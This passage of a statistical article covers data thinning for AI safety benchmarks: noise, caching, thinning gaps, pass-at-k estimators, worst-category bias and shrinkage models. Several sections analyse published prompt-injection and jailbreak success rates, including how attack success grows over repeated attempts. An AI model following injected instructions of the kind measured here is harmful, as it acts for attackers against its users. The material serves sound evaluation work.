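A simulation confirmed the formula by thinning 100,000 values with each of 50 assumed variances. A developer can test the thinning script with the same kind of simulation, but it won't show whether the assumed variance fits the real data.

Suppose again that twenty versions all have a true rate of 10% and a standard error of 3 points, and that ε = 0.6. If the developer assumes a standard error of 2 points, the two parts have a correlation of 0.38. The winner on the first part then averages 7.3% on the second, because the second part shares some of the chance error that made it win. If the developer assumes 4 points, the correlation is −0.27 and the winner averages 13% on the second part. Overstating the noise is the safer mistake here, but it could make a developer reject a good version.

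A developer can check the run noise by repeating the test. The squared difference between two independent averages for the same version and items should be 2d on average. One pair gives little information, but the developer can pool the ratio of the squared difference to 2d over many versions and categories and check whether the pooled ratio is close to 1.

A common error is to count real differences as noise. For example, a developer might use the spread of scores across the twenty versions as the noise, but real differences between versions widen that spread. *Practical limitations for real-life application of data fission and data thinning* (2024) examines this problem in cluster analysis, where the overall variance is the wrong value for the noise within each cluster. Using it makes the two parts correlated and the tests that follow incorrect. The variance within clusters would fix this,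 but to estimate it analysts must already know the clusters they are trying to find.

Incident counts with a varying rate have a similar problem. Suppose an AI agent causes an average of 10 harmful incidents a week, and the weekly count has a variance of 30 instead of the 10 expected for a Poisson count. Splitting the count evenly with the Poisson rule gives parts with a correlation of 0.5. A developer can detect this problem before splitting by comparing the variance of the weekly counts with their mean.

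### Near-copies of prompts

A benchmark may contain the same prompt in several wordings. Suppose a category's 25 items are five prompts in five wordings each, and scores for the same prompt have a correlation of 0.8. The variance of the category average is about 1 + 4 × 0.8 = 4.2 times the value from the usual formula for 25 independent items. The usual standard error is therefore less than half of what it should be, and thinning with it at ε = 0.6 gives parts with a correlation of about 0.6.

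The developer can find groups of near-copies by searching for similar texts, then recompute the standard error with each group as a single unit. If the standard error rises a lot, the original estimate was too small. Near-copies don't affect a split of the runs within each item, because that split treats the list of items as fixed. In an item split, all the wordings of a prompt should go to the same side.

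### Runs that are not independent

Some systems give the same answer on every run, so any split of the runs gives the same rate in both parts. If the deployed model also does this, its score on these items does not vary between runs, so agreement between the parts adds no evidence.

A cache is more dangerous because the system may sample one random answer and return copies of it for the other nine runs, so both parts of the split share the same random error. With 100 items that each have an unsafe rate of 10%, the binomial formula for 1,000 marks gives a standard error of 0.9 percentage points, but the actual standard error is 3 points because only 100 of the answers were sampled independently. Identical text across runs is a sign of caching if the temperature is high enough that the wording should vary.

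Runs can also be affected by the same cause without being identical. A provider may update the model midway through the test, or an overloaded server may cut answers short. Suppose the tester runs the whole benchmark ten times, and each pass shifts the average score by a random amount with a standard deviation of 1 point. If the developer shuffles runs separately for each item, every pass contributes to both parts. With many items, the two parts have almost the same average shift, which has a standard deviation of 1/√10 ≈ 0.3 points.

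Assigning whole passes, six to the first part and four to the second, keeps a shift within one pass from affecting both parts. The tester needs to log which pass each run came from. Passes must still be independent of one another, so a slow drift over the ten passes would remain a problem. Comparing the early passes with the late ones can reveal it.

The developer can check for shifts that affect whole passes by comparing the total unsafe count of each pass. For example, suppose 20 of 100 items produce an unsafe answer half the time and the rest never do. If runs are independent, the total for one pass has a standard deviation of √(20 × 0.25) ≈ 2.2. An observed standard deviation of 5 over ten passes would be strong evidence of a cause shared by the runs within a pass.

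### No unsafe answers, and variances taken from the score itself

Developers often estimate the variance of an unsafe rate as p(1 − p)/n, where p is the measured rate and n is the number of answers. If none of 20 answers is unsafe, this estimate is zero. The normal draw then adds no noise, so both parts are exactly 0%, each with an estimated standard error of zero. But even a true rate of 14% would produce no unsafe answers in a set of 20 about 5% of the time.

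Splitting a count of zero also gives zero and zero, which is correct because no other split is possible. The developer must still calculate the uncertainty from the number of runs. If the second part has eight runs and no unsafe answers, the 95% upper limit on the rate of unsafe answers is 31%.

The same formula causes a subtler problem when the count is above zero. The covariance result of Neufeld and colleagues assumes that the variance used for thinning does not depend on the observed score. Suppose the true rate is 10% and n = 100, so the true variance is 9. A version that scores 4% by luck gets an assumed variance of 3.8, and one that scores 16% gets 13.4. These errors nearly cancel on average, so the covariance stays close to zero. The parts are still dependent because the amount of added noise depends on the full score. A correlation check would miss this dependence.

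Neufeld and colleagues suggest estimating the variance from additional data, which could be a separate set of runs. They leave the case where it is estimated from the same data to future work. A version of this problem arises in survey statistics, where *On Data Thinning for Model Validation in Small Area Estimation* treats the variances as known. The paper acknowledges that they are estimates, but its theory ignores their uncertainty.

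A theorem in *Decomposing Gaussians with Unknown Covariance* (2024) is equivalent to saying that certain normal data cannot be thinned when the covariance is unknown. But with repeated measurements, *Thinning a Wishart Random Matrix* (2025) shows how to thin the sample mean and sample covariance together, even when the true mean and covariance are both unknown.

For a single category tested in ten passes, the method needs only the mean of the ten pass averages, their sample variance and the number of passes. It randomly generates ten stand-in values with exactly that mean and sample variance. If the real pass averages were independent and normal with a common mean and variance, the stand-ins have the same joint distribution as the real averages, and the developer can put six in the first part and four in the second.

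### A trial run with identical versions

A developer can test the whole procedure by entering the same model twenty times as if it were twenty versions. Because the copies have the same true rates, a copy that does well on the first part should do no better than the others on the second part.

For each category, the developer subtracts the twenty copies' average score from each copy's score, separately in each part, and then correlates these differences across the parts. With ten categories and independent errors, the correlation would fall within about 0.15 of zero in most trials. A correlation above that range suggests that the assumed variance is too small or that the runs' errors share a cause, and one below it suggests that the assumed variance is too large. The trial requires as much testing as twenty real versions, and it can't detect errors common to all the copies, such as those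 caused by a lenient judge.

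## Why headline safety scores can change after thinning

Even when the data is split correctly, a metric can have a thinning gap, which is its expected value on a thinned part minus its expected value on the full data. If a metric averages 12% on the full results and 9% on half of them, its thinning gap is −3 percentage points.

A thinning gap that is the same for every candidate shifts all their scores equally, so their order doesn't change. Comparisons are biased by the differential gap, which is one candidate's thinning gap minus another's. For example, if using half the data lowers one version's expected unsafe score by 3 points and a rival's by 7, the rival looks 4 points safer relative to the first version than it would on the full data.

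### Averages have no gap

The plain average unsafe rate has a thinning gap of zero. Each part gets its share of an item's unsafe answers on average, so dividing that count by the number of runs in the part gives, on average, the item's true unsafe rate. Averaging over the items then gives the expected full score.

Thinning doesn't bias a score that is a weighted sum of the counts, as long as the weights are fixed in advance, though the score on a part is noisier than the full score. Such scores include category averages, averages that give severe harms more weight, and differences between two models' averages. The score can be biased if the weights depend on the results, as they do under a rule that drops every item on which no model failed.

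Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, two configurations of the same model, reports that Mythos 5.1 refused malicious coding requests 90.3% of the time. The test used 61 requests, each run ten times. Running each request five times instead would not change the expected refusal rate.

### At least one unsafe answer in k runs

Jailbreaks are prompts written to get around a model's safety training. Jailbreak tests often count an attack on a harmful request as successful if any of several attempts works. As *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (2026) points out, the resulting attack success rate is a share of requests, not of answers. It rises with the number of attempts even if the model stays the same. If each attempt independently works 1% of the time, at least one of 90 attempts will work about 60% of the time.

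If each run on a prompt is unsafe with probability p, then k independent runs are all safe with probability (1 − p)ᵏ, so at least one is unsafe with probability 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ. Halving the number of runs lowers the chance of at least one unsafe run by an amount that depends on p.

In a hypothetical comparison, Model A is unsafe 90% of the time on one prompt in ten and never on the others. Model B is unsafe 1.5% of the time on every prompt.

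| Metric | Model A | Model B | Looks safer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average unsafe rate | 9.0% | 1.5% | B |
| At least one unsafe answer in 5 runs | 10.0% | 7.3% | B |
| At least one unsafe answer in 10 runs | 10.0% | 14.0% | A |
| At least one unsafe answer in 200 runs | 10.0% | 95.1% | A |

With ten runs per prompt, a developer will on average find A safer than B by 4.0 points. An even split leaves five runs per prompt in each part, and B then looks safer by 2.7 points. The thinning gap is −6.7 points for B and almost zero for A, so the differential gap is larger than A's original lead.

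Adding prompts doesn't prevent the reversal. With 100 prompts, B's score on five runs has a standard deviation of 2.6 points, so chance could hide the reversal, but with 10,000 prompts it would be practically certain to appear. Rescaling doesn't fix the comparison either. Doubling the five-run scores gives 14.6% for B, which is close to its ten-run figure, but 20% for A.

The gap depends on how often the model fails each prompt. Let s be the probability that every run of a prompt in an even half is safe. The expected score is 1 − s on the half and 1 − s² on the full data, so the gap is −s(1 − s). It is close to zero when s is near 0 or 1 and largest, at −25 points, when s = 0.5. With ten runs in all, that happens at an unsafe rate of about 13%. The gap can therefore be large for a model that fails many prompts occasionally, but it is almost zero for a model like A, which fails each prompt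 either nearly always or never.

Real models fall between A and B. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* gives results for prompt injection, an attack that hides instructions in text or web pages that an AI agent processes. Strong attacks on Opus 4.5 succeeded 4.7% of the time with one attempt, 33.6% with ten and 63% with a hundred. If every target had been equally vulnerable and the attempts independent, ten attempts would have succeeded 38% of the time and a hundred 99% of the time. Some targets were evidently much harder to break than others.

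The pattern was stronger for the next model, Opus 4.6, when it operated a computer through its graphical interface. VentureBeat reports that, without safeguards, attacks succeeded in 17.8% of cases on one attempt and 78.6% by the 200th. If all test cases had been equally vulnerable, the rate would already have reached 86% after ten attempts.

*The Great Pretender* (2026) measures how reliably a jailbreak works using a related metric, which counts a prompt only if every attempt succeeds. Its expected value for one prompt is pᵏ, which rises when thinning reduces k, so its gap has the opposite sign. Model A would score 3.5% with ten runs and 5.9% with five, and Model B would score practically zero with either.

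### Scoring every model at the same number of runs

The reversal between A and B comes from comparing five runs with ten. A developer can avoid it by choosing a number of runs j and estimating the probability of at least one unsafe answer in j runs from whatever data each part contains. For an item with k runs, x of them unsafe, the estimate is

1 − C(k − x, j) / C(k, j).

C(k, j) is the number of ways to choose j of the k runs, and C(k − x, j) is the number of those choices that contain no unsafe answer. The estimate is therefore the share of choices that contain at least one unsafe answer. Each choice consists of j independent runs, so it contains at least one unsafe answer with probability 1 − (1 − p)ʲ. The estimate is an average over these choices, so its expected value is also 1 − (1 − p)ʲ, which makes it unbiased.

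Programmers use the same formula to calculate pass@k, the probability that at least one of k attempts at a coding task succeeds. *Beyond Pass@k* (2026) credits the formula to the 2021 paper by Chen and colleagues on Codex, a model that writes code. *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability* (2026) describes it as an average over all subsets of the observed runs.

In thinning, each choice of j runs is one possible first part, so the estimate is the share of all possible splits whose first part contains at least one unsafe answer. For the earlier item with 10 runs and 3 unsafe answers, a first part of six runs has no unsafe answer in 7 of 210 equally likely splits. The formula therefore gives 1 − 7/210, or 97%, for j = 6.

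Averaging over splits also reduces noise. For 100 prompts, the standard error of Model B's score at j = 5 is 2.6 points with five runs per prompt and 1.8 points with all ten.

To check a choice, though, the developer has to apply the formula separately within each part. If ten runs are split into six and four, j can be at most 4, the size of the smaller part. With j = 4, both parts estimate the same quantity, 1 − (1 − p)⁴.

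Substituting the measured rate x/k for p in 1 − (1 − p)ʲ gives a biased estimate, and the bias depends on the number of runs. For Model B at j = 5, where the true value is 7.3%, the estimate averages 6.0% with ten runs and 4.9% with five, so a thinning gap of about −1 point remains.

Some testers accept this kind of bias deliberately. *One Success Isn't Reliability* (2026) tested AI agents on 507 business tasks, 20 times each. It used the unbiased formula to estimate the chance of at least one success in k attempts, but estimated the chance that all k succeed by raising the measured success rate to the power k. The unbiased estimate of that chance is zero whenever a task has fewer than k successes, even if it has some. Using the biased estimate may be reasonable for a plot, but scores from parts with different numbers of runs would differ even if the true success rates were the same.

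The common-j formula needs a full set of independent runs, which attack tests don't always provide. Some tests stop at the first success. Their logs still record whether an attack had succeeded by attempt j, so the score at any smaller j is available, but there is no complete set of runs to divide. If an attacker learns from each failure, later attempts are also stronger than earlier ones. The subsets are then not interchangeable, and a random split would mix early attempts with late ones.

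### A reversal in published results

Anthropic's computer use results show that the ranking of two models can depend on j. An automated attacker made 200 prompt injection attempts in each of 14 scenarios. Fable 5.1 followed the injected instructions twice, once in each of two scenarios. Opus 5 followed them five times, all in the same scenario. Fable 5.1 therefore looks safer by the share of attempts that succeeded (0.07% against 0.18%), but Opus 5 looks safer by the number of scenarios with any success (one against two).

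Treating the attempts as interchangeable, the common-j formula gives the expected number of scenarios with at least one success:

| Attempts per scenario | Fable 5.1 | Opus 5 |
|---|---|---|
| 200 | 2.00 | 1.00 |
| 100 | 1.00 | 0.97 |
| 50 | 0.50 | 0.77 |
| 1 | 0.01 | 0.03 |

Opus 5's lead nearly disappears when the attempts are split evenly, and it reverses when only a quarter of them are used. Anthropic rightly treats the two models as indistinguishable at such low rates, since seven successful attacks are too few to rank one above the other.

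The share of attempts that succeed and the number of scenarios with at least one success can also rank models differently when attacks succeed often. Gray Swan, the security firm that built the attacker, trained a stronger version and ran it on 40 coding scenarios, again with 200 attempts each. Without Anthropic's extra detectors for injected instructions, the attacker succeeded in 56.87% of attempts against Fable 5.1 and 40.30% against Sonnet 5 with thinking off, but it succeeded at least once in 38 scenarios against Fable 5.1 and all 40 against Sonnet 5. With the detectors on, it succeeded in 34.09% of attempts against Fable 5 and 18.21% against Opus 5 with thinking, but it succeeded at least once in 39 scenarios against Fable 5 and all 40 against Opus 5.

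Both measures are valid. The share of attempts measures the risk from an attacker who gets one try, while the share of scenarios measures the risk from one who can keep trying. The developer therefore has to choose j based on how people will use the model, then test with enough runs for both parts to support that value.

### Why ten runs cannot stand in for two hundred

The formula works only for j up to k, because you can't choose 200 runs from a set of 10. No other formula gives an unbiased estimate for larger j. Any estimate assigns a number f(x) to each unsafe count x, so its expected value is the sum of f(x) C(k, x) pˣ (1 − p)ᵏ⁻ˣ over all x, which is a polynomial in p of degree at most k. The target, 1 − (1 − p)ʲ, has degree j, so the two can't agree for every value of p when j is larger than k.

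Ten runs of a prompt can rarely distinguish an unsafe rate of zero from a very small one. A prompt with an unsafe rate of 0.5% gives ten safe answers 95% of the time, but over 200 attempts it gives at least one unsafe answer 63% of the time.

Extrapolating beyond k requires a statistical model of how unsafe rates vary between items. *The Great Pretender* assumes that each harmful query has its own fixed success rate and that repeated attempts are independent. The extrapolation then depends heavily on how many items have rates close to zero, which is hardest to estimate from a small number of runs. Thinning makes this worse by leaving fewer runs in each part.

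### The worst hazard category

Safety teams often want to know where a model is weakest, so they look at its highest unsafe rate in any hazard category. This metric has a positive thinning gap because the highest rate tends to be partly inflated by chance, and rates vary more by chance in a smaller sample. This is the same winner's curse as before, applied to the highest score instead of the lowest.

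Suppose a benchmark has 12 categories of 50 prompts, with one run per prompt, and the model's true unsafe rate is 10% in every category. Each measured rate has a standard error of 4.2 points. The highest of 12 independent normal measurements is on average 1.63 standard errors above the mean, so the worst category appears to have a rate of about 17%, 7 points too high. An item split leaves 25 prompts per category and a standard error of 6 points, and the overstatement grows to about 10 points. (Exact calculations with whole numbers of unsafe answers give 7.3 and 10.6 points.)

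The gap of about 3 points would do little harm if every model had it. But call this model C and compare it with Model D, which has a true rate of 20% in one category and 2% in the other eleven:

| Worst-category rate | Model C | Model D |
|---|---|---|
| True value | 10.0% | 20.0% |
| Expected score, 50 prompts per category | 17.3% | 20.0% |
| Expected score, 25 prompts per category | 20.6% | 20.2% |

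D's worst category is so much worse than its others that luck seldom changes which one scores worst, and D's score hardly moves. C has twelve categories tied for worst, so luck decides which one scores worst and makes C's score look worse than it should. On the thinned half, C scores slightly worse than D, even though D's worst category is twice as dangerous as any of C's.

Here the developer can select the category with the highest unsafe rate on the first part and measure its unsafe rate on the second. For C, the second-part rate averages 10%, the true value. For D, it averages about 19%, because the selected category is occasionally one of the eleven safer ones. Since the second-part rate tends to understate the true maximum when the wrong category is selected, the developer should report it as the rate in the selected category.

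Written summaries can bring in the same inflation. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 says its rate of harmless responses was slightly lower than that of Opus 5, "mainly on requests about illegal substances." It also notes improvements and regressions on particular topics in longer conversations. If writers mention a category because it changed most, the measured change will on average exaggerate the real one. (Estimates that pull noisy category scores towards an average reduce this inflation, but their errors also depend on the amount of data.)

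### Thresholds, medians and ranks

A pass/fail rule can have a thinning gap even when the underlying score has none. Suppose a model passes if at most 5% of its answers are unsafe, and the answers are independent. Thinning from 200 answers to 100 raises the chance of passing from 7% to 18% for a model with a true unsafe rate of 8%, and lowers it from 82% to 79% for a model with a true rate of 4%. The measured unsafe rate is unbiased at both sizes, but it is noisier with fewer answers, which changes how often each model passes.

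The developer could lower the threshold on the smaller part to make up for this. With a 3% threshold and 100 answers, the worse model would pass 4% of the time, but the better one would pass only 43%. Changing the threshold reduces one kind of error but increases the other, and it can't restore the lost information.

Median scores can also be incomplete evidence. Anthropic tested whether a variant of Mythos 5.1 with reduced safety training could run covert influence campaigns on simulated social media. It ran two scenarios eight times each at the highest difficulty and reported median scores of 29.5 and 28.5 out of 32. Both fell within the range Anthropic associates with its higher threshold for harmful manipulation, but it called the result inconclusive because scores appeared to have reached the test's ceiling and the targets were simulated users.

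A hypothetical campaign that scores 30 in 70% of runs and collapses to 10 in the rest shows how a median can shift with the number of runs. The median of eight runs averages 27.5, and the median of four averages 25.7. The mean would average 24 in both cases. If scores varied symmetrically around their centre, the median would also have the same average in both cases, so the size of the shift depends on how often runs collapse.

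Noise also changes ranks. Wang found that, as a rule of thumb in capability tests with one run per question, the difference between two models' scores on the same questions has about the same standard error as one model's score. If this also holds for safety tests, the 3-point difference between two versions with true unsafe rates of 7% and 10% would have a standard error of about 3 points on a 100-item benchmark. The safer version would rank first about 84% of the time, or about 76% of the time on 50 items.

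Some published ranks depend on very small differences. In Anthropic's test of malicious coding requests, Sonnet 5 and Mythos 5 both refused 90.7% of the time, and Mythos 5.1 refused 90.3% of the time. With 610 answers per model, the difference is two refusals. Anthropic bolds the best score and underlines the runner-up, and notes that this formatting does not account for the margin of error.

Opus 5's rate of 83.6% differs from Mythos 5.1's by 6.7 points. If the runs are independent, the standard error of that difference from run noise is at most about 1.9 points on the full data and 2.7 on half. An even split would therefore probably keep the two models in the same order, at least for these 61 requests.

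### The data behind current safety scores

Anthropic's September 2026 report on Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 contains both linear and non-linear metrics, and the amount of data behind them varies widely:

| Test | Items | Runs or attempts per item | Metric | Thinning gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Malicious coding requests | 61 | 10 | Average refusal rate | None |
| Influence campaigns | 2 | 8 | Median score | Depends on the spread of scores |
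| Injection in coding | 40 | 200 | Share of attempts | None |
| Injection in coding | 40 | 200 | Scenarios with any success | Negative |
| Injection in computer use | 14 | 200 | Scenarios with any success | Negative |
| Injection in browsing | 110 | 10 | Scenarios with any success | Negative |

A benchmark can have many trials but few informative results. For an external benchmark of prompt injection, Gray Swan selected 1,804 attacks across 37 scenarios. Attackers' success rates against Fable 5.1 were 0.1% for one attempt, 0.7% for ten and 1.0% for fifteen. All three figures come from five successful attacks in 7,124 trials. An even split would leave two or three successes in each part, so one more or one fewer would change any of the rates substantially.

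Many other results have too few runs to split. For example, the AIMS record of XSTest contains 36,450 responses, one from each of 81 models to each of 450 items. Estimating the chance of at least one unsafe answer in two runs from such data requires further assumptions.

Developers also differ in whether they report repeated attempts. VentureBeat compared documents from four companies in 2026 and found that only Anthropic showed how prompt injection success grew with the number of attempts. OpenAI gave a single score for GPT-5.5, Google published no injection benchmark for Gemini 3, and Meta's tests didn't show how success changed with repeated attempts. Readers can't compare these results on a common scale, and the results also come from different attacks.

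Even a detailed table may not let a reader work out how thinning would change the gap between two models. In Anthropic's browser test without safeguards, 29 of 1,100 attempts succeeded against Fable 5.1, in 10 of the 110 scenarios. Against Opus 5, 23 attempts succeeded, in 7 scenarios. With five attempts per scenario instead of ten, the expected number of scenarios with at least one success would be between 6.3 and 9.0 for Fable 5.1 and between 4.5 and 6.5 for Opus 5, depending on how the successes are distributed among the scenarios. These ranges overlap slightly, so a reader would need the number of successes in each scenario to be sure which model would look safer.

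## Why thinning favours simpler statistical models of safety scores

When a hazard category has few prompts, evaluators may estimate its unsafe rate with a statistical model that combines the category's measured rate with information from elsewhere. Thinning can help them choose between such models. But a statistical model fitted to half the information makes larger errors than the same model fitted to all of it, and the increase differs between models. The comparison therefore has a differential gap even when the AI system's own scores have none.

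### Borrowing from other categories

Suppose an AI system has an unsafe rate of 10% in a category of 50 prompts, with one run per prompt. The measured rate has a standard error of 4.2 percentage points, or a variance of 0.0018. If the category's measured rate is 19% while the average over all categories is 10%, some of the 9-point difference is probably luck.

A shrinkage estimator pulls each measured rate towards the average. If a category's measured rate is 19% and the average is 10%, a weight of two thirds on the category's own rate gives an estimate of 2/3 × 19% + 1/3 × 10% = 16%. This adds some bias but removes some noise, and a well-chosen weight lowers the average squared error over all categories.

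Evaluators can also pull each rate towards a prediction made for that category. Kawano, Li and Parker (2026), in *Prediction-Powered Smoothing and Validation for Disaggregated AI Evaluation*, tested this on the accuracy of Microsoft's phi-4 in 34 types of task. They sampled a tenth of the questions, about 27 per type, and compared their estimates with the results on all 9,324 questions. The root mean squared error was 8.2 points for the measured rates and 5.9 for the best model. That model used the share of earlier AI systems that had answered each question correctly, and it pulled the estimates for task types from the same benchmark towards each other. Pulling every rate towards a single average alone barely helped. A safety evaluator might likewise gain most from a good predictor, such as the previous version's unsafe rate in each category.

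When each item has several runs, a beta-binomial model can do the same for items. It treats each item's rate as a draw from one shared distribution, and the item's count across runs as binomial. *Few Trials, Many Metrics* (2026) applies models of this kind to repeated tests of a single AI system.

### Item response models and single marks

Item response theory, a set of methods from human testing, borrows information from other AI systems. Its usual form gives each AI system an ability s, and each item a difficulty b and a discrimination a:

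probability of a good answer = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(s − b)))

An AI system whose ability equals an item's difficulty gives a good answer half the time. The item's discrimination is how sharply the probability of a good answer changes as ability moves away from the difficulty.

In *Item Response Theory for AI Safety*, Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues (2026) fitted this model to eight safety benchmarks, using answers from up to 192 AI systems. After dropping items that did not distinguish between the systems, they had 5,067 items, far more than the number of systems.

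With so few systems, the fits were unstable without shrinkage. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues split the systems into two halves, fitted each half separately, and picked the 25 items with the highest discrimination in the first half. In the second half, those items kept only 28% of their apparent discrimination on AdvBench, a set of harmful requests, and 38% on HarmBench. The winner's curse therefore affects the selection of items too. Adding shrinkage, through prior distributions that pull extreme item values towards typical ones, raised the figures to 68% and 76%.

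They also had to decide how many underlying traits to allow. One trait explained 47% of the variance in the systems' abilities across the eight benchmarks, two explained 69%, and three explained 77%. They chose three, which they named refusal strictness, truthfulness and contextual harm, but they acknowledge that the data don't clearly show whether two or three is better.

Each AI system answered each item once, so an evaluator can't thin these marks but can hold some of them out. In each of 20 random splits, Fonseca Rivera and colleagues held out all the marks of a quarter of the systems. On those systems, a 25-item test of refusal strictness reproduced the full score with an error of 0.047, compared with 0.062 for random sets of 25 items. This shows that the item values carry over to new systems. To check predictions for a particular system, an evaluator has to hide some of that system's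 marks, fit the model to the rest, and predict the hidden ones.

Kawano and colleagues held out marks in this way using people's ratings of chatbots' answers. They divided the sampled ratings in each of 63 groups into five folds, fitted each candidate model to four folds, and compared its estimates with the fifth. The uncorrected comparison picked good models but overstated their error fourfold because the held-out ratings are themselves noisy. After they corrected for that noise and for chance variation in the sample as a whole, the reported error was 1.07 times the true error. Each fit still used only 80% of the ratings, so holding out marks creates the same kind of gap as thinning.

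### Measuring a model's error after thinning

The same three statisticians worked out the theory for thinned data in *On Data Thinning for Model Validation in Small Area Estimation*. They study surveys that cover a whole state or country but reach only a few dozen people in some areas, so an area's average can be as noisy as the score of a small hazard category.

One common check in that field leaves out whole areas and predicts them from the others. One objection is that this tests how well a model extrapolates to an area with no data, while the model is meant to improve the estimate for an area with some data. Thinning avoids this problem.

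The error estimate described earlier is the squared difference between the first-part estimate and the rescaled second part, minus d / (1 − ε), averaged over categories. Here d is the variance of the measured rate. To see why it is unbiased, let δ be the error of the first-part estimate and η the noise in the rescaled second part:

1. The estimate and the rescaled second part differ by δ − η, because both aim at the same true rate.
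2. The square of that difference is δ² − 2δη + η².
3. The two parts are independent and η averages zero, so the middle term averages zero.
4. The average of η² is the variance of the rescaled second part, d / (1 − ε).
5. Subtracting d / (1 − ε) leaves the average of δ², which is the mean squared error.

This argument does not require the statistical model to be correct, so an evaluator can use it to compare any set of estimators. However, δ is the error of a model fitted to the first part alone. The evaluator will publish estimates fitted to all the data, which have a smaller error. The thinning gap here is δ minus that smaller error.

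### The gap in the Fay–Herriot model

The standard model in this field, the Fay–Herriot model of 1979, is simple enough to give the gap exactly. It uses the following quantities for each category:

- y is the measured unsafe rate, θ is the true rate, and d is the variance of y around θ.
- The prediction is a weighted sum of known facts about the category. Without such facts, it is the average over all categories.
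- u is the difference between the true rate and the prediction, and σ² is the variance of u. This is the between-category variance that the prediction leaves unexplained.
- γ = σ² / (σ² + d) is the weight on the category's own result.

The model's estimate is γy + (1 − γ) × prediction. It stays close to y when the true rates differ a lot from the predictions (large σ²) and moves towards the prediction when the measurement is noisy (large d).

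For now, suppose that the model is correct and the evaluator knows the prediction and σ². The gap then follows in four steps:

1. The error of the estimate is γ(y − θ) − (1 − γ)u. The first term comes from noise in the measurement and the second from the pull towards the prediction.
2. These two sources are independent, so the mean squared error is γ²d + (1 − γ)²σ². Substituting the formula for γ simplifies this to σ²d / (σ² + d), which equals γd.
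3. The rescaled first part has variance d/ε instead of d. The weight on it falls to γ(ε) = σ² / (σ² + d/ε), and the error becomes γ(ε)d/ε, or σ²d / (εσ² + d).
4. Subtracting the full-data error gives σ²d / (εσ² + d) − σ²d / (σ² + d), which simplifies to

gap = ((1 − ε) / ε) · γ(ε) · γ · d.

The gap is always positive and shrinks to zero as ε approaches 1. When categories have different variances, the overall gap is the average of this expression over the categories.

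With d = 0.0018 and an even split, two values of σ² give the following results:

| | σ² = 0.0036 | σ² = 0.0009 |
|---|---|---|
| Weight γ on full data | 0.67 | 0.33 |
| Weight γ(ε) on the first part | 0.50 | 0.20 |
| Error on full data | 0.00120 | 0.00060 |
| Error on the first part | 0.00180 | 0.00072 |
| Gap | 0.00060 | 0.00012 |

Both columns could describe correct models of the same AI system. In the first column, the evaluator has no facts about the categories, and their true rates have a standard deviation of 6 points around the average. In the second, the previous version's results predict those rates with an error whose standard deviation is 3 points. The second model relies less on each category's own score, so it loses less accuracy when that score becomes noisier. Its lead over the first model grows from 0.00060 on the full data to 0.00108 on the first part.

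The gap exaggerates this lead but can't reverse it, as long as the evaluator knows both models' predictions and variances. At any split fraction, the error σ²d / (εσ² + d) increases with σ², so the better of two correct models still has the smaller error.

Because γ(ε) is always less than γ, the gap is also less than

((1 − ε) / ε) · γ² · d.

*On Data Thinning for Model Validation in Small Area Estimation* recommends this bound as a quick diagnostic because it requires fitting each model only once, to the full data. In the example, the bound is 0.0008 for the first model and 0.0002 for the second. The second model's lead of 0.00108 on the first part is larger than the first model's bound, so the gap can't explain the whole lead. An estimated lead would also contain noise, which the bound doesn't account for.

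### When the coefficients are estimated

In practice, the evaluator has to estimate the coefficients that turn known facts into predictions. This adds a term g to the error of each category:

g = (1 − γ)² · xᵀ [Σ xⱼxⱼᵀ / (σ² + dⱼ)]⁻¹ x

Here x lists the facts about the category, including a 1 for the overall level, and the sum runs over all categories j. The gap grows by g computed with the first part's variances minus g computed with the full data's variances. This extra term is also positive, because a smaller first part makes the coefficients less certain and puts more weight on the predictions they produce.

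If all categories have the same variance d, the average of g is (p/m)(1 − γ)d, where p is the number of coefficients and m is the number of categories. A model with as many coefficients as categories has predictions that reproduce the raw rates, so its total error is d, the same as theirs.

A reversal between two correct models can occur when the coefficients are estimated. Suppose the benchmark has 12 categories, and reducing σ² from 0.0036 to 0.0009 takes six coefficients. The evaluator still knows σ².

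| | One coefficient, σ² = 0.0036 | Six coefficients, σ² = 0.0009 |
|---|---|---|
| Error on full data | 0.00125 | 0.00120 |
| Error on half | 0.00195 | 0.00216 |
| Gap | 0.00070 | 0.00096 |

The larger model is slightly better on the full data but clearly worse on half. The smaller model is better at any split fraction below about 0.77. Choosing the wrong model here would do little harm, because the two are nearly tied on the full data.

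Adding coefficients can therefore reduce the gap by explaining more of the differences between categories, but it also increases the gap because more coefficients are harder to estimate. The formulas alone don't determine which effect is larger.

The authors measured the balance using employment rates in 281 areas of California. They drew samples from 1.76 million census survey records, which they treated as the whole population so that they knew the true rates. Their models contained 6, 18, 30 or 42 spatial terms, which are map patterns based on which areas share a border. A model with few terms produces a smooth map, and adding terms lets the estimates vary more between neighbouring areas.

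In all six sampling designs, models with more terms had larger gaps at any given split fraction, averaged over 50 samples per design. The differences were largest when the first part was small and shrank as it approached the full data. In this setting, the disadvantage of estimating more coefficients outweighed the benefit of explaining more of the variation, so the method selected too few terms when the first part was small. Hazard categories can't be placed on a map, but an evaluator who adds many predictors to a model of a dozen categories faces the same problem, probably more severely, since there are fewer categories from which to estimate each coefficient.

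### Separate rates or one pooled rate

The gap can cause a larger mistake when the candidates include a model that is simple and wrong. At the extremes, an evaluator could report each category's measured rate with no shrinkage, or one pooled rate for every category.

Suppose again that d = 0.0018, and that the true rates have a variance of 0.0025 around their average, or a standard deviation of 5 points. Separate rates have an error of d, which rises to d/ε on the first part. The pooled rate has an error of 0.0025 because it leaves out the differences between categories. If there are many categories, the noise in the pooled average hardly matters, so the error stays at 0.0025 whatever the split fraction.

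| Estimator | Error on full data | Error on half |
|---|---|---|
| Separate rates | 0.0018 | 0.0036 |
| One pooled rate | 0.0025 | 0.0025 |
| Shrinkage with the best weight | 0.0010 | 0.0015 |

Separate rates are better on the full data, but the pooled rate is better on half of it. The pooled rate is better whenever the split fraction ε is below 0.72, because 0.0018/ε is then greater than 0.0025. With only 12 categories, the noise in the pooled average is too large to ignore, and allowing for it lowers the threshold to 0.66.

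Repeating the split with other seeds, or testing more AI systems in the same way, would only confirm the wrong answer. The error estimate is an unbiased measure of how well each method would work with half the data, and pooling really is better with that much data.

The last row of the table suggests including a shrinkage estimator among the candidates as a partial remedy. With a suitable weight, this estimator beats both extremes on the full data and on half of it, which avoids this particular reversal. But the evaluator has to estimate the weight, and a small benchmark gives little information about how much the true rates vary.

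### The category that pooling hides

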